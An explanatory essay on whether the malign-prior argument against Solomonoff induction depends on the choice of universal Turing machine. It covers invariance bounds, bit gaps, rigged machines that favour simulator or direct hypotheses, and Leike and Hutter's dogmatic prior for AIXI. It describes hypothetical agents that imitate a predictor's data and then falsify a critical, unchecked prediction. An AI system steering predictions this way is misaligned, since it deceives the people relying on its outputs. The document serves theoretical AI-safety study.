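# How the malign-prior argument depends on the choice of universal Turing machine

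## What is the malign-prior argument, and where does the reference machine enter it?

The malign-prior argument is an objection to Solomonoff induction, an idealized mathematical method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, gives shorter programs more weight, and bases its prediction on what those programs print next. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that some of the shortest programs that fit the data would simulate whole universes. The inhabitants of such a universe could deliberately imitate the data and later falsify a prediction for their own ends. Whether such programs are among the shortest depends partly on the programming language used to measure their length.

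### Machines, programs and the universal prior

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter next. Most Turing machines do a single job, but a universal one can do the job of any other if its input starts with a description of that machine. General-purpose programming languages such as Python are universal in this sense. There are infinitely many universal machines because there are infinitely many ways to encode a description. The reference machine, U, is the universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths (a second reference machine is called V).

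Programs for U are strings of bits, and usually no program is allowed to be the beginning of another, so that a machine reading from left to right can tell where each one ends. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* meets this requirement by putting the length of the description in front of the description, and the length of that length in front of both. In a simplified version, a description of 13 bits gets the prefix 111101101. The four 1s show that the length has four binary digits, the 0 ends the count, and 1101 is 13 in binary. The machine then reads exactly 13 more bits, so it needs no end marker.

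Now suppose that the input to U is a run of coin flips. The chance that the flips begin with one particular program of n bits is 2^−n, so a 10-bit program turns up once in 1,024 tries and an 11-bit program half as often. The universal prior on U, written M_U, gives a string x the probability that the output of U begins with x when coin flips are the input:

M_U(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

Here |p| is the length of p, and the sum runs over the minimal inputs p that make U print x, meaning those that no longer do so if their last bit is removed. As *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains, no minimal input is a prefix of another, so a sequence of coin flips can start with at most one of them, and their probabilities can be added without double-counting. Because some inputs make U print x and then nothing more, the probabilities of the two possible next bits can add up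 to slightly less than one, which doesn't affect the argument.

The description length of a hypothesis, L_U, is the length in bits of its shortest program on U. A million zeros in a row have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have none much shorter than the flips themselves. Between these extremes, description length depends heavily on what the machine already contains. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) illustrates this with *Hamlet*. You can send someone the full text, a compressed file if they have the software to unpack it, or a one-line download command if they are online. The title is enough for someone who knows the play by heart. A universal machine can also have *Hamlet* built in, so that a short program outputs the whole play.

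An inductor is any person or system that predicts its data with a universal prior. After seeing data x, it assigns probability M_U(x1) / (M_U(x0) + M_U(x1)) to the next bit being 1. After 0101, for example, it compares the total weight of the programs that print 01011 with the total weight of those that print 01010. It discards any program that has printed a wrong bit, and the rest keep their relative weights. No real inductor could do this exactly, because no program can compute M_U. The argument is about the ideal inductor and, by extension, anyone who approximates it or reasons about it.

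If some program of L bits prints the ideal inductor's data correctly for ever, then M_U(x) is at least 2^−L for every initial stretch x of the data, however long. The inductor's total surprise therefore never exceeds L bits, where a prediction that gave the truth a probability of 2^−k counts as k bits of surprise. Over an endless run of data the errors must shrink toward zero, but the bound limits only their sum. An inductor could stay within it and still predict flawlessly for a century, then go badly wrong once on the question that mattered.

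### Christiano's argument

In Christiano's example, someone feeds a camera's output, bit by bit, to the universal prior and uses the predictions to make decisions with money at stake. The most obvious program for predicting this data is the direct hypothesis, D, which runs the true physics and reads the camera's data from the right place in it. The physics may be quite short, but reading the data is awkward because the program has to pick out one planet and one sensor on it, then specify how the sensor's state turns into bits. Christiano grants that D would still be much shorter than anything existing compression software could produce, but he thinks it is long enough that another program could compete with it.

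1. Simple universes produce agents. A few rules and a plain starting state are enough for a large, lawful universe. A familiar example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. Run a rich enough universe for long enough and, Christiano supposes, life will evolve somewhere in it, become intelligent and spread. The program need not describe these agents, any more than the laws of physics describe people.

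2. The agents find an output channel they can control. A program that runs a universe also needs a rule for picking out the bits it prints, and this rule is the output channel. In the Game of Life it might be one particular cell, read at regular intervals. The agents work out their own physics, list the simplest ways in which anybody might read bits out of their world, and take charge of those places. They can use many channels at once.

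3. They imitate data that matter. The agents simulate other universes and look for inductors who are about to rest an important decision on a universal prior. Then they send those inductors' data down the channel. They concentrate on inductors whose version of the prior gives the agents' own universe a lot of weight, in a passage of Christiano's that nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, reproduces. This choice of targets goes by the name of the anthropic update.

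4. They distort a chosen prediction. By now the program has matched every bit of the data and carries as much weight as its length allows. At a moment of their choosing, the agents send the bit that serves their purposes instead of the bit that the camera will record.

A prior is malign if simulated agents with aims of their own control its predictions on important questions in this way.

The most discussed version of the argument is a later restatement by Xu (2020), *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. It has more votes and comments than any other post on *Malign Prior Arguments*, a page that collects this literature on the discussion forum LessWrong. Xu compares four programs that predict what a certain person will type next. The first simulates the person and the room, the second the whole Earth, the third the universe from its beginning, and the fourth a different universe whose inhabitants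 are simulating this one. The beginning of the universe is probably simpler to write down than the state of a room, so the third program may well be shorter than the first two, even though finding the typist inside it takes many bits.

Xu uses an invented dialect of Python to explain how the fourth can be shorter still, even though it contains an extra universe. In this dialect, every character of code has to appear ten times in a row. The shortest way to write nearly any program of some length is therefore to write a single command, "exec", with each letter repeated ten times, and give it ordinary Python as quoted text. Such a program doesn't use any safety feature of the dialect, because it does all its real work in ordinary Python.

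Xu also addresses the objection to step 4 that a program which predicts honestly and then cheats must be longer than one which only predicts honestly. An explicit instruction to cheat would add length, but the program doesn't need one. The agents' decision to cheat results from the simulated history, like everything else they do, so it adds nothing to the code.

It may still add something to the effective length, since not every civilisation would take up the project. If only one such civilisation in a thousand does, the hypothesis's weight falls by a factor of a thousand, just as it would if its program were about 10 bits longer. This is why Christiano can treat rather eccentric behaviour as adding little to the effective length.

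Critics have pressed Christiano hard on step 2. They object that the inhabitants of a simulated universe can't see how a program reads bits out of it, and that if they can only guess, most of their guesses will be wrong. Christiano replies that most reading rules would also fail to pick out any given camera, and that the people who built the camera made no effort to make it easy to read, whereas the agents would try very hard to be easy to read. His reply seems right, but it rests on a judgement about what simple reading rules look like, and nobody has a proof either way.

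nostalgebraist has a different worry. Agents in a computable universe cannot compute the universal prior, or simulate anyone who does, so they must be studying some approximation. A practical approximation would favour fast programs, and a program that evolves a whole civilisation before printing anything useful is extremely slow. Replies under the post defend the idealisation: one can assume that competent agents approximate the prior well without knowing how they do it.

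Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, lists what the simulators' universe would need. It must be simple and evolve intelligent life by itself. If the program spelled out what intelligence is, a direct hypothesis could use the same definition to find its inductor without a second universe. Life must also arise early enough that the moment to start reading takes few bits to specify. The agents must care about influencing other universes and have computing power to spare for it. Wyeth, a former sceptic, now finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but still guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

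### The bit gap

All those disputes would arise on any reference machine. The choice of machine starts to matter when we compare program lengths, which requires a little notation.

The simulator hypothesis, S, is a program that runs another universe whose inhabitants control the output and imitate the inductor's data. The bit gap on machine U is the difference between the two description lengths:

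G_U = L_U(D) − L_U(S)

When G_U is positive, the simulator hypothesis has the shorter program, so its weight is greater by a factor of 2 to the power G_U.

Suppose D is 500 bits long and S is 480. The 20-bit gap makes the odds in favour of S 2^20 to 1, or 1,048,576 to 1. Suppose the camera then delivers a billion bits, and both programs print every one correctly. Bayes's rule changes the odds between two hypotheses only when they give the data different probabilities. Here both give every bit a probability of one, so the odds are still 1,048,576 to 1, and more data of the same sort would not change them.

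At the first bit that a decision depends on, D prints 0 and S prints 1. If these are the only two programs left, the inductor gives 1 a probability of about 0.999999. The camera records 0, which eliminates S and leaves D in control of the predictions. The inductor has acted on the wrong prediction, but its added surprise is only about 20 bits, well within the 500 that the guarantee allows.

If the gap had been −20 bits, the same arithmetic would have favored the direct hypothesis by a million to one, and the simulators' wrong bit would have had almost no effect on the prediction. The two cases differ by 40 bits, or five bytes, which is the space a five-letter word takes up in a plain text file.

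This picture simplifies by counting only the shortest program of each kind. Longer programs can make up for their length if there are enough of them. About a thousand programs, each 10 bits longer than the shortest, together weigh as much as the shortest does alone. Wei Dai relies on this in a comment that Wyeth reprints. In Dai's example, the simulators run a trillion copies of the inductor's world, and each copy is another place from which a program could read the same data.

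Dai also divides both hypotheses into laws of physics, starting conditions, and a pointer to the data's location. If the two universes share their laws, as Dai assumes for simplicity, the laws cancel and the gap depends on the starting conditions and the pointer. Wyeth sees an advantage for the simulators in the pointer. The universal prior does not favor data from an inductor over data from the inside of a star or a cloud of dust, so the direct hypothesis needs bits to locate an inductor among everything else. Simulators who care only about decision-makers have already narrowed that search. For Wyeth, the question is then roughly whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to write than a pointer to the inductor does.

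### Where the machine enters

Whether one program takes more bits than another depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, lists this dependence as one of two well-known problems with the method, the other being that the prior is uncomputable. *Realism about the external world* (2026) says that algorithmic information theorists usually regard the choice of machine as largely insignificant because the priors of any two universal machines agree up to constant factors. This is reasonable for theorems about the long run. But the malign-prior argument compares two particular programs, and a constant factor of a million, which is only about 20 bits of program length, could change which one has more weight.

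The choice of machine most visibly affects how many bits it takes to describe the simulators' universe. Christiano guesses that Turing machines with only two to four internal states can run universes rich enough for life, and that such a universe and its output channel take a handful of bits. He adds: "Exactly how many depends on exactly what computational model we are using." Xu quotes program lengths for the Game of Life that range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. A language with built-in operations on whole grids can express the Game of Life in very little code, while a plainer one needs extra code to define the grid, find each cell's neighbours and count them.

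The length of the direct hypothesis also depends on the machine, through both its physics and its pointer to the camera. A language designed for linear algebra might shorten quantum mechanics considerably and leave the Game of Life about the same length. The gap is the difference between the two programs' lengths, so a machine that shortens both by the same amount leaves it unchanged. A low byte count for a toy universe therefore reveals little about the gap without the length of the inductor's own world in the same language. In Dai's example, both universes obey the same laws, so the laws cancel on every machine, and changing the machine can affect the gap only through the starting conditions and the pointers.

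The choice of machine also affects what the simulators decide to do. Xu recommends that they look for inductors whose machine gives the simulators' universe a very short description, since they can influence those inductors most. But they cannot observe which machine an inductor outside their universe uses, so they have to infer it from their own physics and what they know about the habits of other civilisations. In a story Christiano later wrote to illustrate the argument, the simulators discover that their physics fits a Turing machine with 22 states. They also know that perhaps one civilisation in a million defines its universal prior with Turing machines, so they treat the discovery as a clue to who the inductors might be and choose whose data to imitate accordingly. If they settle on inductors who use V while the actual inductor uses U, they will probably imitate somebody else's data,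 and the first bit that fails to match will rule out their program.

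## What does the invariance theorem guarantee, and what does it leave open?

The invariance theorem is the standard answer to the worry that program length depends on the machine. It limits how much any description can lengthen when we switch reference machines, and the limit is the same for every hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, credits Solomonoff's 1964 paper with an early indication of the result. Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at the same measure of complexity later in the 1960s.

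### The theorem and its proof

Take two reference machines, U and V. An interpreter for U on V is a fixed string of bits, i, that makes V behave like U. After reading i, V treats whatever comes next as a program for U and prints what U would have printed. The translation constant c(U,V) is the length of the shortest such string. For every hypothesis h, the theorem is:

L_V(h) ≤ L_U(h) + c(U,V)

To prove the theorem, let p be the shortest program for h on U, so that p has L_U(h) bits. If V is given i followed by p, it reads i, simulates U, and runs p. So V has a program for h that is L_U(h) + c(U,V) bits long, and its shortest program for h can't be longer than this. The same i works for every hypothesis, so the constant doesn't depend on h.

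Swapping the machines gives L_U(h) ≤ L_V(h) + c(V,U), where c(V,U) is the length of an interpreter for V that runs on U. The two constants can be very different. An interpreter for a bare language may take a few lines to write in a rich one, while an interpreter for the rich language takes pages of code in the bare one.

In Xu's dialect of Python, each letter is written ten times. The dialect's interpreter for ordinary Python is the "exec" command, which takes 40 letters, two brackets and two quotation marks, for a total of 44 characters, or 352 bits at eight bits each. A Python program of 1,000 characters could take up to 10,000 in the dialect if written out in full, but it takes only about 1,044 if passed to "exec" as quoted text.

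The proof relies on a particular meaning of "universal". Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, require every machine T to have an index, a string of bits such that U, given the index followed by p, prints whatever T prints when given p. Some machines can compute everything U can but don't meet this requirement. Suppose W accepts only programs in which every bit appears twice, then runs U on the undoubled version. An n-bit program for U needs 2n bits on W, so no constant limits the increase for all programs. Starting the program with an interpreter wouldn't help, because the bits after it would need doubling too. Xu's dialect meets the requirement only because the tenfold rule doesn't apply to quoted text.

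### From single programs to whole priors

The theorem has a counterpart for priors. For every string x,

M_V(x) ≥ 2^−c(U,V) × M_U(x)

The bound follows from feeding coin flips to V. The chance that the first flips spell out i is 2^−c(U,V). If they do, V behaves like U from then on, and the remaining flips are still random, so V prints x with probability M_U(x). Programs that begin with i therefore give x the weight on the right-hand side, and other programs may add more. Wood and colleagues prove the general result by sorting a machine's programs according to the index they begin with. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that a change of machine adds at most a constant to description lengths, which becomes a multiplicative constant on the prior.

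This version is useful because M_U(x) counts every program that prints x, not only the shortest. The same reasoning works for any class of programs defined by what they do. The class of all simulator programs, for example, includes the many that are slightly longer than S and the ones in Dai's example that each read a different copy of the inductor's world. Putting i in front of a program makes it exactly c(U,V) bits longer but doesn't change which universe it runs, so the translated program still belongs to the class. The total weight of the class therefore falls by at most a factor of 2^c(U,V), and the same is true of the class of direct programs.

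The limits below hold with the same constants if we define the bit gap using the total weight of each class instead of its shortest program. The gap is then the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two weights. So pointing out that one side has many more programs than the other doesn't get around the theorem or improve on it.

### How far the bit gap can move

To find the largest possible gap on V, let the direct hypothesis lengthen as much as the theorem allows and the simulator hypothesis shorten as much as it allows:

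L_V(D) ≤ L_U(D) + c(U,V)

L_V(S) ≥ L_U(S) − c(V,U)

The second line is the theorem with U and V swapped and its terms rearranged. Subtracting it from the first gives G_V ≤ G_U + c(U,V) + c(V,U). Swapping D and S gives the lower limit, G_V ≥ G_U − c(U,V) − c(V,U). The gap can therefore move by at most the sum of the two constants in either direction. The theorem guarantees that the gap keeps its sign only if its absolute value on U exceeds that sum.

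In the earlier example, D is 500 bits long on U and S is 480, a gap of 20 bits in the simulators' favour. If c(U,V) is 7 and c(V,U) is 5, the gap can change by at most their sum, 12, so on V it is between 8 and 32 bits. In the worst case for the simulators, D shrinks to 495 bits and S grows to 487. The odds are still 256 to 1 in their favour, so the prior is malign on both machines. If D and S are the only programs left, an inductor using V gives the simulators' bit a probability of about 0.996.

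Now suppose that each constant is 50. The gap on V can then be anything from −80 to 120. For example, V might have built-in operations that suit the true physics, so that D takes only 470 bits, while the simulators' universe needs extra code and S takes 510. Neither length has changed by more than 50 bits, as the theorem requires, but the gap is now −40. Changing only the machine has moved the odds to about a trillion to one in favour of the direct hypothesis, and the simulators have lost their influence.

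Constants of 50 don't force the sign to change. If both programs had grown by 30 bits, the gap would still be 20. The theorem can show that the sign is the same on V, but showing that it has changed would require estimating the lengths of D and S on V itself.

*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls description length "nearly independent" of the machine, and adds that the constant is of reasonable size for reasonable machines. Whether the constant is small enough to ignore depends on what we compare it with. A constant of 50 bits is negligible relative to a million-bit shortest description of a string, but it is a tenth of the length of a 500-bit direct hypothesis and two and a half times a 20-bit difference in length between two hypotheses. Two long programs can have nearly equal lengths, so a constant that is small relative to either length may still be large relative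 to the difference.

Sterkenburg points out that it matters whether we choose the machines or the sequence first. If we fix two machines and then study longer and longer sequences, the difference in complexity per bit goes to zero, because a fixed constant is spread over more bits. But if we fix a sequence and then choose the machines, its two description lengths can differ by any amount. The malign-prior argument is closer to the second case, because our physics and the simulators' physics are fixed and the open question is which machine to measure them with. A sufficiently rigged machine can have either program built in, so no finite gap between their lengths holds on every machine.

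### What more data changes

Defenders of Solomonoff induction often reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate, and in one precise sense they are right. Given any two universal priors, each assigns every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that the other assigns it, so the two agree about which events have probability zero. Neth combines this with a 1962 theorem of Blackwell and Dubins to show that, as both priors are updated on the same data, their largest disagreement about any future event shrinks to zero, except on a set of data sequences that has probability zero. Sterkenburg notes that such exceptions do exist for any two universal priors. If the data come from a computable source, though, both priors converge to the source's true probabilities with probability one, and so to each other.

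Switching machines also adds little to the total error. Taking logarithms of the inequality for priors shows that an inductor using V accumulates at most c(U,V) more bits of surprise than an inductor using U on the same data. If the constant is 50, the inductor using V falls behind by at most 50 bits, however many observations it makes. Over a billion observations the average excess is tiny, but 50 bits still leave room for two predictions that each give the truth a probability of one in a million, since each adds about 20 bits of surprise.

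D and S have made the same predictions so far, so the data haven't changed the odds between them, which is a problem for the washing-out reply. In the second example above, the odds stay at 2^20 to 1 for the simulators on U and 2^40 to 1 against them on V. The two inductors have seen identical data and made nearly identical predictions, but their odds for the simulators still differ by a factor of 2^60.

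This is consistent with the convergence theorem, which concerns the largest disagreement over any future event, not just the next bit. One such event is that the bit at the critical moment, perhaps years away, will be a 1. If D and S are the only programs left, the inductor using U gives this a probability of about 0.999999, and the inductor using V gives it about one in a trillion. They agree only once the camera has recorded a 0 and eliminated S, and this agreement comes just after the decision that depended on it. The theorem can't rule this out because it gives no date by which the priors must agree.

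Neth gives a much simpler example with the same structure. One Python program prints zeros forever, and another prints ten zeros and then ones. After ten zeros, both programs fit the data perfectly, and some universal machines give the second more weight than the first. The same is true if ten is replaced with a billion. Neth accepts the long-run result but points out that it does not remove this short-run dependence on the machine.

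Even the long-run result may fail for real forecasters, who can only approximate a universal prior. Neth's argument starts from a construction that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Given any computable predictor, you can write a program that computes the predictor's next forecast and then prints a bit that the forecast gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never learns it and gives the whole sequence probability zero. A different approximation may give the same sequence a positive probability. The two then disagree about which sequences have probability zero, so the convergence theorem no longer applies. Neth cites a later result by Nielsen and Stewart that such forecasters can move toward complete disagreement as they see more of the same data.

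### Does the machine matter only for short sequences?

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the choice of machine is a problem only for short sequences. They concede that if x is short, then for any continuation we like, we can find a machine that predicts it. But they say that as x gets longer, the prediction becomes independent of the machine. They also suggest avoiding short sequences altogether by putting background knowledge in front of the data. At the extreme, this could be all of science, which would make every sequence long.

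S outputs the whole sequence, even if it is a billion bits from a camera preceded by the whole of science. Simulators who can reproduce the camera's record can in principle reproduce the inductor's libraries too, and every page they copy correctly leaves the odds between D and S unchanged. Background knowledge helps when it contains something that one hypothesis predicts and the other doesn't. D and S make the same predictions up to the critical moment, so the sequence up to then affects their relative odds no more than an empty one would.

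Rathmanner and Hutter's own formulas give some idea of how long a sequence would have to be. For a computable sequence, they report that the probability of a wrong prediction at step n is at most

C × 2^−L_U(n)

where L_U(n) is the description length of the number n, and C depends on the sequence but not on n. For a complicated source C is enormous. The probability is a ratio with M_U(x) underneath, and M_U(x) may be as small as 2^−L_U(D). With a 500-bit direct hypothesis, C can be 2^500 or more, and then the formula allows any probability at all until L_U(n) exceeds 500. A number that takes 500 bits to describe has roughly 480 binary digits. By this measure the camera's record would be short until it contained more than 10^140 bits.

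Even that wouldn't settle the matter permanently, because some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. Rathmanner and Hutter note that after 1,000,000 ones in a row, a universal prior gives a zero slightly more probability than it does after 982,093 ones, because a million is a simpler number. Both probabilities are tiny, and the probability of a zero after n ones has a finite sum over all n, but the bound weakens at every simple number, however large.

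They also give a second bound, which comes closer to what the washing-out reply needs. It limits the errors still to come after n bits, and its main term is the number of bits needed to specify the true source to someone who already has those n bits. Their example is a complicated picture of about a million bits, repeated forever. The bound allows roughly a million errors at the start but only a few after the picture has appeared once, because the rest of the sequence repeats it.

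The same idea puts a limit on the bit gap. Consider a roundabout program that runs S until it has printed n correct bits, uses that record to work out D, and then runs D. It makes all of D's predictions, so the shortest program for D can't be longer than this one:

L_U(D) ≤ L_U(S) + L_U(n) + L_U(D|x) + k

Here L_U(D|x) is the number of extra bits needed to specify D given the record x, and k is the number of bits needed to join the pieces together. Moving L_U(S) to the left side shows that the gap is at most L_U(n) + L_U(D|x) + k. We can choose n to be any convenient round number, as long as it comes before the simulators' first false bit. If n takes 10 bits, specifying D takes another 15 and joining the pieces takes 10, the gap can't exceed 35 bits, however simple the simulators' universe is.

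This limit can tighten as the record grows and makes the true physics easier to identify, but it isn't tight enough to make the prior safe. A gap of 35 bits still means odds of 34 billion to one in favor of the simulators. The constant k also depends on the machine, so even here the data haven't removed that dependence.

### Wentworth's objection and Christiano's reply

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, makes the strongest use of these guarantees in a review posted under *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. With enough data, no computable method predicts better than the universal prior in any computable world. Simulators who use their predictions for influence must therefore make errors, and in the long run they lose all their weight as a result. Wentworth concludes that the problem must go away if the inductor gets enough data before we ask it for any output. He admits that nobody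 can say how much is enough, because the amount depends on an uncomputable constant.

If every false prediction is eventually checked against the true data, changing the machine makes little difference to this argument. If the direct hypothesis D takes 500 bits, the inductor's total surprise is at most 500 bits, which allows at most 25 predictions in which it gave the truth a probability of one in a million. On a machine where D takes 550 bits, the limit rises to 27. Two more mistakes matter little over a lifetime of predictions, unless one of them is catastrophic.

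Wentworth points out that the guarantees, including the convergence results, assume a computable source, and a world whose events depend on the output of a universal prior isn't computable. If an inductor's predictions affect what happens next, two inductors with different machines may receive different data, and no theorem guarantees that they will come to agree.

Christiano's reply also concerns computable worlds. If we can't get feedback on some important decisions, and the simulators can recognise which ones, they can send false predictions for those decisions and imitate the data faithfully everywhere else. Giving the inductor more data beforehand doesn't expose them, because they have no reason to falsify their predictions of that data.

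*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a setting in which this could happen. A person thinks in a sealed room for a year, and the inductor receives what they produce only when the year is over. Meanwhile, other people use the inductor to predict it. Throughout that year, the odds between D and S stay where the reference machine set them at the start. If the users act on the prediction and the true answer never arrives, S loses no weight for its false prediction.

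The limit on total surprise counts only predictions that the inductor can compare with the data, so it does not apply to unchecked decisions. However many of these the inductor made, the simulators would keep their 20-bit advantage on U, and the direct hypothesis would keep its 40-bit advantage on V. The initial difference between the machines causes only a few extra errors when feedback arrives, but without feedback it would affect every decision.

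Christiano agrees that the problem is unimportant if we get feedback on every important decision and have time to recover from a bad one. Wentworth replies that the feedback could come before the decision. It would be enough to know the right answer in every kind of case that the simulators could recognise, and to train the inductor on such cases. Christiano answers that we would also have to find those cases in advance, because the first one we missed could be catastrophic.

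## Can a machine be built that makes the prior malign or safe?

A machine that makes the prior malign and one that makes it safe are both easy to build, at least in theory. A universal machine must be able to run every program, but the definition doesn't limit how short the program for one favoured hypothesis can be.

### A machine with the simulators built in

Take an ordinary reference machine U and the two hypotheses of the running example: a direct hypothesis of 500 bits and a simulator hypothesis of 480. Let s be the 480-bit simulator program itself. The rigged machine, V, works like this:

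1. V reads the first bit of its input.
2. If the bit is 0, V reads nothing more. It runs s, which is part of its own table of rules, and prints whatever s prints.
3. If the bit is 1, V hands the rest of the input to U and prints whatever U prints.

V is universal because if an index makes U behave like some machine T, the same index with a 1 in front makes V behave like T. What V does with inputs that start with 0 doesn't affect this. Wood and colleagues required a universal machine to print nothing unless its input begins with an index, but Young (2026) proves in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* that dropping this requirement leaves the class of priors unchanged.

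Every program for U also runs on V with a 1 in front, so no description grows by more than one bit. The direct hypothesis now takes 501 bits. The simulator hypothesis takes one, the single bit 0. The bit gap is therefore

G_V = (L_U(D) + 1) − 1 = L_U(D)

which is 500 bits. On U the odds in favour of the simulators were about a million to one, and on V they are about 10^150 to one.

The invariance theorem permits this because one of the two translation constants is large. The interpreter for U on V is the single bit 1, so c(U,V) is 1. In the other direction, an interpreter for V on U, followed by a 0, is a program for S on U. No such program is shorter than 480 bits, so c(V,U) is at least 479. In practice the interpreter is s plus a few bits of connecting code. The gap has moved by 480 bits, nearly the most the theorem allows.

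The builder of V does need a simulator program that matches the inductor's data. If s prints a wrong bit early, the inductor discards it, and all the remaining programs are programs for U with a 1 in front. The extra bit halves every weight, which leaves their ratios unchanged, so from then on V gives exactly the same predictions as U.

### The mirror image

Let d be the 500-bit program for the direct hypothesis, and let V′ be a machine that runs d when the first bit is 0 and passes the rest of the input to U when it is 1. The direct hypothesis takes one bit on V′ and the simulator hypothesis takes 481 bits, so the gap is −480 bits. The odds are about 10^144 to one against the simulator hypothesis.

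This protection works against all simulators at once. The program d starts with half of the prior. All other programs that match a record x, including every simulator, have a combined weight of ½ M_U(x), which is tiny when x is long and complicated.

A builder can also include both programs and choose the length of each code word. If 00 runs s, 01 followed by a hundred zeros runs d, and 1 passes the rest of the input to U, the simulator hypothesis takes 2 bits and the direct hypothesis takes 102, a gap of 100. By varying the code words, the builder can set the gap to any whole number from −480 to 500.

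### Bad priors for an agent

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more general result. If ξ is a universal prior and ρ is any other enumerable prior, then the mixture qξ + q′ρ is also a universal prior. Here q and q′ are fractions that add up to at most one, and q is greater than zero. A prior is enumerable if a computer can approximate its probabilities from below, with estimates that never fall. The mixture is universal because ξ gives every enumerable hypothesis positive weight, and multiplying these weights by q and adding q′ to the weight of ρ keeps them all positive.

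The machine V is the case where both fractions are one half and ρ assigns probability 1 to the output of s. Other machines can favour ρ much more. If q is one in a million, ρ gets the other 99.9999% of the prior, and every other description grows by only 20 bits.

The lemma is about mixtures of hypotheses, but it also applies to machines. *A Generalized Characterization of Algorithmic Probability* (Sterkenburg, 2017) reports that every universal mixture is the prior of some universal machine, and closes a gap in the original proof. So whatever we can do by reweighting hypotheses, we can also do by choosing a machine. Young's main theorem covers mixtures of universal priors, so averaging over machines produces another universal prior.

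Leike and Hutter use the lemma to attack AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Unlike an inductor, AIXI chooses an action at each step, and it receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which are programs that take the agent's actions as input and print observations and rewards. AIXI weights these environments by a universal prior and picks the action with the highest expected total reward, counting later rewards for less.

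Leike and Hutter's *indifference prior* is for an AIXI that counts reward only from its first m steps. If there are two possible actions at each step, the machine reads m random bits before the environment program starts and uses them as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to the environment. For example, if AIXI must choose between two doors and the prize is behind the left one, the mask sends it left half the time, whichever door it chooses. The same happens at every step in every environment, so all actions have equal expected reward and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because it has no program of m bits or fewer. The construction also stops working if the agent's lifetime grows while the machine stays the same.

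The *dogmatic prior* is more disturbing. Pick any computable policy, such as doing nothing. Leike and Hutter describe an environment, ν, that behaves just as the universal prior ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows the policy. The first time the agent departs from it, ν sends the agent to what they call hell, where the reward is zero for ever. The dogmatic prior is the mixture

½ν + (ε/2)ξ

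where ε is a small positive number. As long as the agent obeys, ν and ξ give identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights.

Suppose ε is 0.01 and total reward ranges from 0 to 1. If AIXI disobeys, it expects no reward from ν. It can expect at most 0.0099 from ξ, which has slightly less than 1% of the weight, even if ξ gives the maximum reward. So AIXI obeys whenever obedience has an expected value above 0.01.

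Leike and Hutter calculate that programs for the ordinary machine become only about 7 bits longer on this dogmatic machine. The interpreter that runs the dogmatic machine's programs on the ordinary one is longer because it has to contain the policy, just as the interpreter for V has to contain s.

The policy can be very bad. If the task is to predict a sequence, with a reward for each correct bit, the policy could get only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI would follow it and do worse than random guessing. More generally, for any computable policy there is a machine on which AIXI earns almost exactly as much reward as that policy in every environment. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI. A decade later, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives the dogmatic prior as a notable example of a universal prior that keeps AIXI from learning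 to act well.

Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds a *Gödel prior*, which affects a computable relative of AIXI. This agent uses a program only if it can prove that the program doesn't overstate the reward it will bring. Before running anything, the prior's rigged machine spends some time looking for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, and it would print an impossible value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the search always fails, so the machine prints what U prints for every input. But the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so the agent can't verify any program and never acts. Every program has the same length on both machines, so the bit gap is the same too. The Gödel prior harms an agent that has to prove things about its machine, but it would not affect an inductor that uses only the weights.

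### Why an agent can stay wrong for ever

A dogmatic AIXI never discovers that there is no hell, because it would have to disobey to find out. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration. At the start the agent has little to go on except its prior, and the prior leads it to avoid the observations that would correct it. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to.

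Extra exploration can fix this in the long run. Leike and Hutter cite Tor Lattimore's BayesExp agent, whose average performance approaches the best possible on any machine. But it must try actions that it considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Leike writes in his thesis that in environments with inescapable traps, an agent that is sure to learn the best behaviour will also end up in a trap.

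An inductor that only observes does not have this problem, because its predictions don't affect the data it receives. For any data, an inductor on V accumulates at most c(U,V) more bits of surprisal than one on U, and here c(U,V) is 1.

One bit seems far too little for a machine that favours the simulators by 10^150 to one. The table shows where the surprise occurs if D and S are the only programs for U that match the record and the true data then contradict the simulators' first false bit.

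| | U | V (s built in) | V′ (d built in) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of D, in bits | 500 | 501 | 1 |
| Length of S, in bits | 480 | 1 | 481 |
| Bit gap | 20 | 500 | −480 |
| Surprise before the false bit | 480 | 1 | 1 |
| Surprise at the false bit | 20 | 500 | almost 0 |
| Total surprise | 500 | 501 | 1 |

An inductor on U accumulates 480 bits of surprise while the record is coming in, because its prior is spread over countless programs that might match. Only 20 bits remain when the simulators send their false bit. On V the total is almost the same, but nearly all of it falls on the one prediction that the simulators chose to falsify. The simulator program starts with half the weight on V, so the entire record accounts for one bit of surprise and the false prediction for the other 500.

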